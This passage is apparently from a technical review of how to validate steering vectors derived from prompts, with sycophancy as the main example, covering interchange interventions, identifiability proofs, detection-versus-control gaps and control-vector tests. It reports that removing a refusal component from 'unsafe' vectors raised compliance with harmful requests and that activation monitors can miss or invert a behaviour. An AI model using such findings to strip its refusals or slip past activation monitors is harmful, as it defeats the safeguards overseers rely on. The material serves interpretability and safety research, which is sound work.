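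Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the departures by adding a penalty to the training of DAS. The penalty grows with a swapped activation's distance from the average of natural activations that have the same values of the high-level variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the departures without lowering interchange accuracy. On artificial data, directions trained with the penalty alone transferred better to new classes than directions trained on behaviour. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

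### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Copying the whole activation, or whole-state patching, involves no learning, so it can only transfer what the network computed. Yet in published results, a learned direction often has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods like DAS, DAS's typical score is two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen.

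They measure the output by the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. Let w be the gradient, which says how fast the log odds rise as each entry of the activation increases. For small changes, the effect of copying everything is w·Δ, and the effect of copying the part along a unit direction d is:

effect(d) = (w·d) · (d·Δ)

If we split the activation into orthogonal components, these effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. One component can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other components together move the output in the opposite direction.

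For example, if the gradient is (3, −2) and the difference is (1, 1), copying both dimensions has an effect of 3 − 2 = 1. Copying only the first has an effect of 3, and copying only the second has an effect of −2. If the first dimension is praise, the second is hedging, and a sycophancy prompt increases both, then a researcher who copies only the praise dimension gets three times the effect that the prompt has through this activation.

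A larger effect can't count as evidence for a cleaner direction, because it can also come from changing the activation in ways the input didn't. In the example above, the praise direction would be the better measurement, since it isolates a disposition that hedging partly hides. But Tanyel and Ayvaz give another example in which the difference is (1, 0), so the input changes only the first dimension, and the gradient is (1, 1). Copying the first dimension gives an effect of 1, the same as copying the whole activation. Copying the direction halfway between the difference and the gradient gives 1.21, because it also moves the activation along the second dimension, which the input didn't change.

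For a single pair, the largest effect that any direction can have is:

½ · (w·Δ + ‖w‖·‖Δ‖)

For the gradient (3, −2) and the difference (1, 1), the maximum is about 3.05. The network and the inputs determine this maximum, and the training objective determines how close a learned direction gets to it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained DAS with different objectives from the same starting points, at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation reproduces the full effect exactly. The usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards a higher probability of the source answer but sets no target level. It gave directions whose median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect, depending on the model. When they instead penalised the squared distance from the full effect, DAS typically ended within about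 3% of it.

In six tasks on singular and plural verbs, the original pairs changed the noun as well as its number, and the change of noun could have cancelled part of the effect of the whole. With new pairs that changed only the number, the excess remained about the same, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. So the excess in these tasks doesn't come from the change of noun.

A comparison of DAS with whole-state patching in six smaller models covered 18,221 combinations of layer and word. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was copied along with it, but DAS still shifted the output, mostly by small amounts.

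Much of the excess comes from attention. A learned direction can make the last token attend more strongly to the altered word, even where patching the word's whole activation leaves attention unchanged. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed attention at its base-run values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while patching the whole activation kept 90% of its effect.

### A check to report beside a learned effect

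Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any site where a learned direction has an effect:

1. Copy the whole activation at that site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use whichever setting gives the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, treat the excess as a product of the training objective.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

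They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of this check for a film review in a small Qwen model, where the swap should turn a positive verdict into a negative one. It gives effects as multiples of the full effect of changing the review.

| Site | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
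| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last activation before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching shows that "cherished" at layer 10 is the less important of the two words, although the learned effects alone suggest the opposite. By layer 10, little of the verdict still depends on the activation at "cherished", and the learned direction works by drawing attention back to the word.

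Interchange accuracy can fail to show the excess because it measures only whether the answer changed. If both swaps change every answer, both score 100%, even if one has three times the effect of the other.

The check measures the size of an effect, not what the direction represents. In Makelov and colleagues' study, a residual-stream direction that they had validated by other means also had a larger effect than the whole activation, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. A larger effect shouldn't disqualify a direction, but the direction then needs other support.

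### Concept DAS

Bao and colleagues argue that rewarding high probability makes steering prone to overfitting. Their 2026 method, Concept DAS, performs the same swap as DAS but trains it to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

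Suppose a prompted model begins its verdict with "Wonderful" 70% of the time. Cross-entropy would be lower for a direction that raises this to 99%, but the divergence is smallest when the steered model also uses the word 70% of the time and spreads the remaining 30% over other words as the prompted model does. The divergence is therefore a better target for a vector meant to act as the prompt does.

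Tanyel and Ayvaz included this objective in their tests. At the last activation before the output, its median effect for each model was 0.91 to 1.06 times the full effect, so it removed most of the excess. It was less successful inside the network. Of 4,630 sites where copying the whole activation had no clear positive effect, cross-entropy still found an effective direction at 4,300 and Concept DAS at 3,720.

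Concept DAS is trained to match the output of the complete source run, whichever site it alters. Even if a site normally contributes only 10% of the prompt's effect, the objective rewards a direction that produces the full effect from that site. In a separate experiment, Tanyel and Ayvaz used a squared-error loss to train DAS to match the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, and the learned effects stayed close to that target. So a vector trained with Concept DAS may imitate a sycophancy prompt's output well, but its success at layer 16 wouldn't show that the prompt works through layer 16.

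### A difference in means can pass too easily

Most prompt-derived vectors come from subtraction rather than training, so they have little of this excess. Outside the name task, the difference in means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching in Tanyel and Ayvaz's six smaller models. But the subtraction itself explains the close match. With a single pair of prompts, u points exactly along Δ, so copying along u copies the whole difference. With many pairs whose differences are similar, it copies most of each difference. The effects therefore match closely whether the difference consists of sycophancy, wording or the fact of being instructed.

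The toy vector from the section on averaging shows what a better test could reveal. It was (2, 1.5, 0), with 2 for the disposition and 1.5 for "I have been instructed", so the unit vector u is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The table gives the shift along the disposition's dimension after a swap from each of three kinds of source run.

| Source run | Its difference from the base run | Shift with the toy vector | Shift with a pure disposition vector |
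|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be sycophantic | (2, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Sycophantic without being told | (2, 0, 0) | 1.28 | 2 |
| Told to do something unrelated | (0, 1.5, 0) | 0.72 | 0 |

The two vectors are indistinguishable with the usual source run, but a source run with an unrelated instruction shows that the toy vector is contaminated. A source run told to write in short sentences contains no sycophancy, yet a swap along the toy vector still moves the base run 0.72 toward sycophancy. As in Makelov and colleagues' illusion, the direction combines two things, so variation in one moves the other.

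The source run could also contain a different question. If the high-level model is right, copying the disposition's value from a run about an essay into a run about a poem should make the language model flatter the poem. The swap is easiest at a single token, such as the last one before the answer, because the other tokens in the two texts won't match up position by position.

### How much of the evidence concerns dispositions

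Almost all the measurements in this section concern a single next token. Tanyel and Ayvaz score the choice between two tokens, and they use base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. GPT-2's task was to produce one name or one fact. Grant and colleagues' worked examples are artificial networks with a handful of units, and their largest experiment repeats an earlier DAS study of a simple reasoning task. Tanyel and Ayvaz also state that they tested interchanges rather than steering, so their figures don't transfer to vectors added during generation.

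The theory carries over more easily than the figures. The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole for any output that changes smoothly with the activation, including the log odds that the next word begins a compliment. But a disposition appears over hundreds of tokens, and each token depends on the ones before it. A small excess at every token could accumulate into a large difference in the answer, or the model could correct for it.

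Sentiment is the closest of these tasks to a trait. Earlier research reported that a direction learned with DAS had 109.8% of the effect of copying the whole activation in Pythia-1.4b. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with the original code and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85 to 137%, so the direction's effect may not exceed that of the whole activation. They also cite a study of moral framing by Konrad and colleagues (2026). In that study, a linear classifier could detect a question's framing from the activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The framing direction was nearly at right angles to the one that determined the verdict. By the formula for the largest effect, a learned direction could still change the verdict in that case.

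Several experiments cover parts of the test for dispositions themselves. Removing a refusal vector, as in the experiments across languages, resembles the removal step, except that it deletes the component instead of setting it to its value from a matched run. Geiger and colleagues note that deletion experiments can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that holding attention fixed during refusal steering reduced the steering's performance by only 8.83%. Refusal vectors therefore seem to depend little on the attention effect that inflates learned directions.

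For prompted personas, Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements of Δ provide the values needed for a swap, but their replacement model did not copy the prompt's own component along a fixed vector. Sun and colleagues' cache transplant copied values from a prompted run, but it corresponds to the whole-state reference rather than to a swap along a single direction. The test for sycophancy would combine the two approaches. It would use Heyman and Vandeputte's matched runs, swap only the component along the persona vector, and compare the result with swapping the whole activation at the same tokens.

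## What successful steering or detection does not show

Most evidence for prompt-derived vectors is simpler than a swap between matched runs. Researchers add the vector and see behaviour change, or they find that activations along the vector predict the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify such evidence with a scheme from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Pearl separates three levels of causal question, and evidence at one level doesn't answer questions at a higher one. For a sycophancy vector, the levels look like this:

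| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations further along the vector go with more flattery? | Flattery can be read from this layer |
| Intervention | Does adding the vector increase flattery? | Adding it here increases flattery on prompts like those tested |
| Counterfactual | The model praised this weak poem. Would it have done so with a smaller component along the vector? | The component made the difference to this answer |

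Steering experiments intervene on the model, so they can show that a vector is what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. Calling the vector the model's variable for sycophancy is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model itself uses this component when it flatters. A control handle might not be that variable, because the vector may mix several concepts or work through one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe. Other vectors may also work equally well, in which case steering gives no reason to single out this one.

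At the third level, anyone can rerun a language model on the same prompt, with the weights and random choices fixed and the component made smaller, and see whether the praise disappears. The rerun shows how changing a list of numbers affects the output, but this tells us about sycophancy only if the component represents sycophancy, which is the point in dispute.

The conclusions researchers can draw also depend on what they can vary. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them. A contrast between instructions has the same problem, because sycophancy and being told to be sycophantic change together.

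Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals to see how often papers overstate their evidence. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a method's success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations under which the method would fail elsewhere. They are responding to a pragmatic school, associated with the researcher Neel Nanda, that judges methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Their argument applies to the reply that a steering vector only has to produce the intended behavior.

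### The proof that many vectors have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors steer a model in the same way. For small changes, steering shifts the model's output scores by approximately:

change in output ≈ a · J(x) · v

J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the activation. Each slope says how fast that token's score rises with that entry on the input x. The null space of J(x) contains every vector v₀ for which J(x)·v₀ = 0, so adding such a vector has no effect in this approximation. It follows that:

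J(x)·(v + v₀) = J(x)·v

If v₀ is in the null space, so is every multiple of it, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect as v.

The argument works only if the null space of J(x) contains nonzero directions. With 4,000 entries per activation and 50,000 tokens, every direction could in principle affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that outputs vary along far fewer dimensions in practice, so the effective rank of J(x), roughly the number of directions that matter, is much lower than 4,000. But a low effective rank means only that the remaining directions have little effect, not that they have none.

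A more serious gap is that J(x) depends on the input. Suppose that praise for a poem rises with h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are two entries of the activation, and agreement with a user's wrong arithmetic rises with h₁ + 3h₂.

| Vector | Effect on praise | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 0 |

The four vectors are indistinguishable on the poem, but all four can be told apart on the arithmetic question. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs on every input and at every strength. To meet this definition, the difference between the vectors must have no effect for any input, but the proof covers one input at a time.

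Even a few inputs may have no ineffective directions in common. If 3,000 of 4,000 dimensions are ineffective for each input, and those dimensions are unrelated from one input to the next, two inputs have 2,000 in common, three have 1,000 and four have none. Real inputs probably have many more in common, but the proof doesn't establish how many. It also relies on a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the steering coefficient rises.

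In their other argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath multiply the activation by an invertible matrix A and change the next layer's weights to compensate. Adding A·v in the altered network then has the same effect as adding v in the original. But a researcher who steers an existing model works with only one of these networks, and adding A·v there generally has a different effect from adding v.

They also list four conditions under which a unique vector could be recovered. One is that researchers observe the same persona in many contexts with different incidental features. The arithmetic question in the table helps in this way. The others are that the traits vary independently, that the vector has few nonzero entries, and that vectors at successive layers are related in a known way.

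### Random additions and near-opposite vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they added a random component at right angles to the steering vector and compared answers steered with the original and altered vectors. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

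Most of the gaps were small, but some exceeded 0.2, and d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.7 means that an answer steered with the higher-scoring vector scores higher than one steered with the other about 69% of the time. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these values to noisy scoring, but noise should lower d because it increases the spread of the scores.

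The small gaps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the random component had a length of only 1. If the steering vector had a length of 10, the two versions would have a cosine of 0.995, and similar answers would be expected. A random direction also has little overlap with any particular direction. Nguyen and colleagues, who studied whether models admit to using hints, calculate that the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by only 0.016 to 0.020 in models of this kind. A random addition of length 1 would therefore move the activation by about 0.02 along a direction that controls politeness.

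Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. These shifted the next-token scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as the steering vector did, so the model's output was clearly sensitive to them. The most likely next token stayed the same in 81 to 96% of cases, but the definition requires identical output.

They put more weight on a ratio of two changes in the output. The numerator is the change from adding a random perpendicular vector to v, and the denominator is the change from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio was below 1 in all six combinations of model and trait, which they take as support for the theory. But the sizes of the two changes to the activation are enough to explain a ratio below 1. If v has length L, the addition moves the activation by L, while the replacement moves it by about √2·L. A model equally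 sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71, and the six reported ratios average 0.70.

In another part of the study, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from the directions along which activations vary least. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether this estimate matches the null space of the Jacobian. It may not, because directions with little variation can still affect the output. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the dormant unit never varies on normal inputs, but changing it has twice the effect of changing the unit that carries the signal.

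Two methods of extracting a vector for the same trait produced vectors with similar effects, although the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. A cosine of −0.54 is far outside what chance would produce and means that the vectors point partly in opposite directions. Both could still increase politeness. They are about 123 degrees apart, so a direction midway between them is about 61 degrees from each. If politeness depended only on that midway direction, each vector would have 48% of the effect of an equally long vector pointing straight along it.

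A simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect, since two ineffective vectors would also produce similar scores. Ruling this out requires comparing both steered scores with the unsteered model's score, for each trait and at the coefficients used. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably moved behaviour in the intended direction, but an average over traits could hide a failure for the near-opposite pairs. Ineffective vectors can still be moderately similar to one another. In Qwen-3.5 9B, Nguyen and colleagues' vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, yet steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

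### What training finds in place of the difference

Vectors that demonstrably work provide better evidence of non-uniqueness. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors in Gemma 3 12B that gave meaning to codenames. In one task, the training data gave the distance and direction from "City 12345" to various real cities, and they tested whether the model could name the hidden city and answer other questions about it. In another, the codenames were random six-letter names for Python functions. Training changed only a vector added at the codename and left the model's weights fixed.

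For these tasks, the obvious candidate for the right vector is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". Adding this difference in early layers also worked well on the test, but the trained vectors barely resembled it. A vector trained for one function was no closer to the simple difference for that function than to the differences for other functions. Five training runs for the same function with different random seeds also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

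Part of the explanation may be the starting point. Each run began with a random vector of length 1, and the training didn't use weight decay, a common setting that shrinks whatever the task doesn't need. Suppose that every run adds the same useful component, with a length of 0.5. Two finished vectors then have a cosine of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, although everything they learned is the same. The random part would lie in a null space, since it remains only because it has little effect on the task. If this is the reason, runs that start from zero should produce much more similar vectors. If those vectors still differ, the model can probably reach the same answer in several different ways.

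Wang and colleagues propose that the model already represents the hidden city or function, and that training finds a way to activate that representation. Low cosine similarities are compatible with this proposal, but they make it hard to claim that any one trained vector is the representation. The comparison also covers only cities and functions, so it is unclear whether a trained vector for sycophancy would differ as much from the vector obtained by subtraction.

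There are limits to how many vectors can produce the same behaviour. Nadaf cites a report of more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors for one behaviour. If only one direction affected that behaviour, a typical vector among 800 perpendicular vectors of equal length could have at most about 1/28 of its length along that direction. So either those vectors were much longer than the most efficient one, or many directions lead to the behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, did not find such abundance. It trained three mutually orthogonal vectors at layers 14 and 15, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. This would be expected if a few directions account for most of the effect and the first vector lies along the best of them.

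### Directions that detect a behaviour but do not control it

A difference in means can serve as a detector as well as a steering vector. Good detection shows only an association, and a direction that detects well may give almost no control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an example using questions about things that don't exist. From layer 5 onwards, one direction perfectly separated invented names from real ones. Adding this direction didn't make the model decline to answer and even increased fabrication, apparently because it strengthened a mechanism that copies the name into the answer.

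The direction that made the model decline was a weak detector. Its cosine with the detection direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees toward it, which left a cosine of 0.97 with the original, raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a difficult set of questions. The cosine between two vectors therefore doesn't establish how similar their effects are.

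The gap between detection and control also appears in work closer to dispositions. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) studied empathy in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding a direction taken from the response tokens changed a judge's empathy scores by at most 0.20 points. Removing directions also had little effect, except in Gemma, where removing the direction for recognising a user's feelings lowered the score by 0.53. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma's activations that distinguishes whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, but steering along it didn't reliably change how much risk the model then took. This could be specific to tasks with numerical answers, according to the paper.

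Some directions, as mentioned under amplification, detect a behaviour but push against it. In summer, a running air conditioner is a reliable sign of hot weather, but switching one on cools the room. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* found many such cases in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, on five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. The procedure was:

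1. For each attention head, compute the difference in means between its outputs on texts with the concept and texts without it.
2. Keep the heads whose vector separates the two groups well. The usual cutoff was an AUC of 0.85, which means that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it 85% of the time.
3. Steer each head separately at more than 40 coefficients, positive and negative, and discard those that damage the output.
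4. For each model and concept, choose the three vectors with the largest inverted effects and the three with the largest normal effects.

The selection procedure gave 45 inverted vectors and 45 normal ones. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, but wealth-seeking fell steadily as the vector's coefficient rose. The inverted effects also held on test questions not used in the selection. Inversion exists in every combination of model and concept, but the counts don't measure how common it is, because the procedure picked equal numbers of the most extreme inverted and normal cases.

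The paper then measured how steering one head affects later heads that also detect the concept. With normal vectors, the later heads' outputs moved toward those they produce for texts with the concept, and with inverted vectors they moved in the opposite direction. The average shift distinguished inverted from normal vectors with 81% accuracy, without the model having to generate text. The shift helps identify inverted vectors but does not explain why they are inverted.

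This measure can be used to correct Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers the heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. The paper reversed the sign for heads that the measure marked as inverted, then searched again for the best number of heads and coefficient. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The table gives truthfulness scores for Gemma, which scored 0.71 without steering.

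| Aim | Same sign for all heads | Inverted heads reversed |
|---|---|---|
| More truthful | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Less truthful | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With the same sign for every head, the attempt to make the model less truthful made it slightly more so.

These experiments steer single attention heads, but a persona vector comes from the residual stream and so combines many heads. If some parts of the vector are inverted, they partly cancel the effects of the rest, and the inverted parts can't be detected from the behaviour score.

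### What non-uniqueness costs

If (2, 0) and (3, −1) raise praise for poems equally, either will do for controlling a model in an application that involves only poems. The choice matters when the vector is applied to inputs unlike those in the tests, such as the arithmetic question. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace (a group of related directions), while editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating an individual element.

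A vector that steers well may still fail as a monitor, which measures the activation's component along the vector to catch sycophancy as it arises. In the poem example, the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) steer equally well, and activations of (3, 0) and (0, 3) both add 3 to praise. But a monitor based on either vector detects only the activation that lies along that vector. Researchers therefore have to test a monitor separately, on answers they know to be frank or flattering. The inverted vectors show that a vector can pass this test and still steer the wrong way.

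A difference-in-means vector has an advantage over a trained vector here because it comes from variation that occurs in the model's activations. Braun also found that it is repeatable, but repeatability does not show that it is the only vector that steers well or that the model uses it.

This problem is most serious for claims about what a model represents. Steering can show that a vector makes the model more sycophantic even if a hundred other vectors do the same, but steering alone does not justify calling that vector the model's sycophancy direction, because the same evidence would support the claim for each of the others. A claim about what all the effective vectors have in common would avoid this problem. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* offers one candidate, because vectors added at most layers of a Llama model produced similar average shifts in the activation at the last layer. Sycophancy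 vectors might likewise cause a common change later in the network, even if the vectors themselves look unrelated.

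## How to validate a prompt-derived vector

Many different vectors can raise a sycophancy score, so a high score isn't enough to validate one. Researchers can also examine what a vector contains and compare its effects with those of control vectors that each represent a rival explanation.

### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In simplified form, its encoder gives the features these values:

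f(h) = max(0, W·h + b)

W has one row per feature, and b has one learned constant per feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which its value is high. An obvious way to inspect a sycophancy vector is to feed it to the encoder and see whether the top features concern praise and agreement or something else, such as exclamation marks.

Mayne and colleagues used their corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B to show why decomposing a steering vector with an autoencoder misleads. The vector's two strongest features had values of 95.04 and 36.34. A vector of zeros produced the same top two features, at 89.06 and 35.94. Steering vectors are much shorter than the activations on which researchers train autoencoders, so the input-dependent term W·h is small and the result comes almost entirely from the constant b. Lengthening the vector doesn't help, because the top feature's constant,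 86.20, offsets a component that ordinary activations have but the vector lost in the subtraction.

The encoder also can't give a feature a negative value. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility contrast, 51.2% were more active on the negative side, so the vector should point away from them, but the autoencoder gives them a value of 0, as if they were irrelevant. It can also produce false positives. One feature that was active on the negative prompts points almost opposite (a cosine of −0.82) to another that was rarely active on either side. The vector points away from the first and therefore toward the second, and only the second appears in the result. Similarly, a sycophancy vector that mainly reduces hedging could seem to contain something unrelated.

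Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the feature values. Both inputs are then normal activations, and the differences can be negative, but each difference includes the errors of two decompositions.

### Training an autoencoder on the differences

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, take another route, which they call Steering Vector Dissection:

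1. Record the activation at every answer token in a positive and a negative set of texts.
2. Pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, and subtract.
3. Train a small autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, about four of them active at a time, and no constant in its output, so it rebuilds each difference purely by adding features.
4. Steer the model with each feature, and have a language model describe how the answers change. Discard features that are irrelevant, unreliable or duplicates.

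This avoids both earlier problems, because differences are this autoencoder's normal input and it can learn "less hedging" as a separate feature.

Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the method to two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One vector contrasted medical answers with general ones. In Qwen's layer 20, it split into components for cell signalling, treatments, diseases, and a habit of framing any topic in terms of research findings. The last component is stylistic, and an answer about medicine doesn't need it.

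They also had a judge name the main new concept in each steered answer and measured how similar the names were. In seven of eight comparisons, the separate features gave more consistent concepts on average than the difference in means, partly because of the filtering in step 4. The exception was Qwen's layer-13 vector for unsafe answers, which was very consistent because it mostly represented cyberattacks. A vector can therefore affect answers consistently and still represent the wrong concept.

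The unsafe vectors also contained features for rejecting a request or calling it illegal. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed one of these features from each vector and measured compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and layer | No steering | Unsafe vector | Without the rejection component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
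| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

In three of the four cases, the original vector did nothing to make the model comply. Removing the rejection component helped in two of those three. This component seems to act like the inverted directions in attention heads, which accompany a behaviour but counteract it.

For sycophancy, researchers could break the differences between flattering and frank answers into components, then remove one at a time. The descriptions of these components come from steered text, so they indicate what a component does when added, not what it does when the prompt is present.

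### Turning a vector back into text

If a piece of text has the same effect on activations as a vector, reading the text might reveal what the vector contains. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* searches for such text. It adds a vector at four layers, on the template tokens between the user's prompt and the answer, and records the resulting activations as a target. It then looks for 20 tokens to append to the prompt that bring the activations as close as possible to this target. In each of 250 rounds, the search uses the gradient of the error to propose replacement tokens, tries 512 candidates, and keeps the best.

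It converts text back into a vector by subtracting the activations without the added tokens from the activations with them. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B answered 30 English prompts in German.

| Intervention | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| Original vector | 90.0% |
| Optimised text, one per prompt | 86.7% |
| Vector recovered from each prompt's own text | 63.3% |
| Average of the recovered vectors | 80.0% |

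Most of the effect remains after converting the vector to text and back, and averaging again helps. The method is less useful so far for inspecting a vector, because the optimised text is mostly unreadable. It is also a circular test of what the vector contains, because the search optimises the text to match everything in the original vector. Any confound in that vector could therefore carry over to the text and the recovered vector.

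Similar activations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. A vector meant to stop refusals produced harmful answers to 50% of harmful requests at its best setting, while the text optimised to imitate it did so for only 27.3%. Yet 90.9% of the answers produced with the text contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so researchers who only counted those phrases would have judged the imitation a success.

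### Checking the vector against requested levels of a trait

A sycophancy vector should give higher readings when more sycophancy is requested in the prompt. Karny and colleagues had a language model write five system prompts requesting a trait at each level from 1 to 5. They measured the component of each prompt's last activation along the trait's vector, then fitted a straight line relating this component to the requested level. R² is the share of the variation in the component that the requested level explains.

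| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humour, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average fit on the same prompts. They also noticed that shorter prompts gave larger values even when the meaning was the same, so the measurement depends on prompt length as well as the trait.

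A prompt that demands extreme sycophancy is probably also more emphatic than one that asks for a little, so a vector for emphatic instructions would also pass this test. Researchers could check whether the vector tracks emphasis by requesting five levels of an unrelated trait.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studies a direction trained to predict which tasks a model prefers, using a design that makes topic a less likely explanation. The task's text stays the same while the prompt changes the model's attitude to it. For example, the prompt says that the model hates cheese, and the task is a maths problem that mentions cheese. Changes along the direction correlated at 0.86 with changes in the model's choices. The same design could use one weak poem and several personas, some of them flatterers. The paper claims only that such a direction exists, because other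 directions at right angles to it also tracked preferences.

### Three kinds of control vector

Behavioural controls start from the possibility that any sufficiently disruptive vector would have had the same effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this for Contrastive Activation Addition on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests covered 109 different combinations of model, vector, layer and coefficient. For each one, Raj drew 20 control vectors of each of three kinds:

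- **Random vectors of equal length.** These test whether the size of the push is enough.
- **Vectors from shuffled labels.** Raj swapped the positive and negative sides of each pair with a probability of one half, then averaged and rescaled as usual. This keeps the data and the method but destroys whatever consistently separates the two sides.
- **Vectors matched on disruption.** Raj scaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about other behaviours as much as the real vector did, to within 10%. The measure was the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

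The gain is the increase in the probability of the intended answer on questions not used for selection. The real vectors' mean gain was 0.124, or about 12 percentage points. The last column shows how often the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its own controls' gains.

| Control | Mean gain of the controls | Real vector clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
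| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Matched disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the first two controls on persona vectors and found that the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger.

The near-zero means don't show that the random and shuffled vectors have no effect. A random or shuffled vector is as likely as its exact opposite. If one raises sycophancy by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, the mean is 0 even though both steer. The last column is more informative, and the shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat on that measure.

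In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They used 320 controls of each kind, all matched on disruption. One kind lay within the eight directions along which activations vary most. The real vector's effect was 4.23 on their scale.

| Control | Cosine with the real vector above 0.5 | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls that beat the real vector |
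|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Main directions of variation | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 |

The four shuffled vectors that did better all had cosines above 0.8 with the real one, so they were close to being copies of it. The typical size of this cosine is roughly:

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference for one pair, u is the real vector scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The formula doesn't include the number of pairs, so more data won't make the shuffled vectors less similar to the real one. In the toy example from the section on averaging, each difference has a length of 3.9 and a component of 2.5 along the mean, so A is 0.64. Luo and colleagues calculated 0.61 for their vector and measured 0.58.

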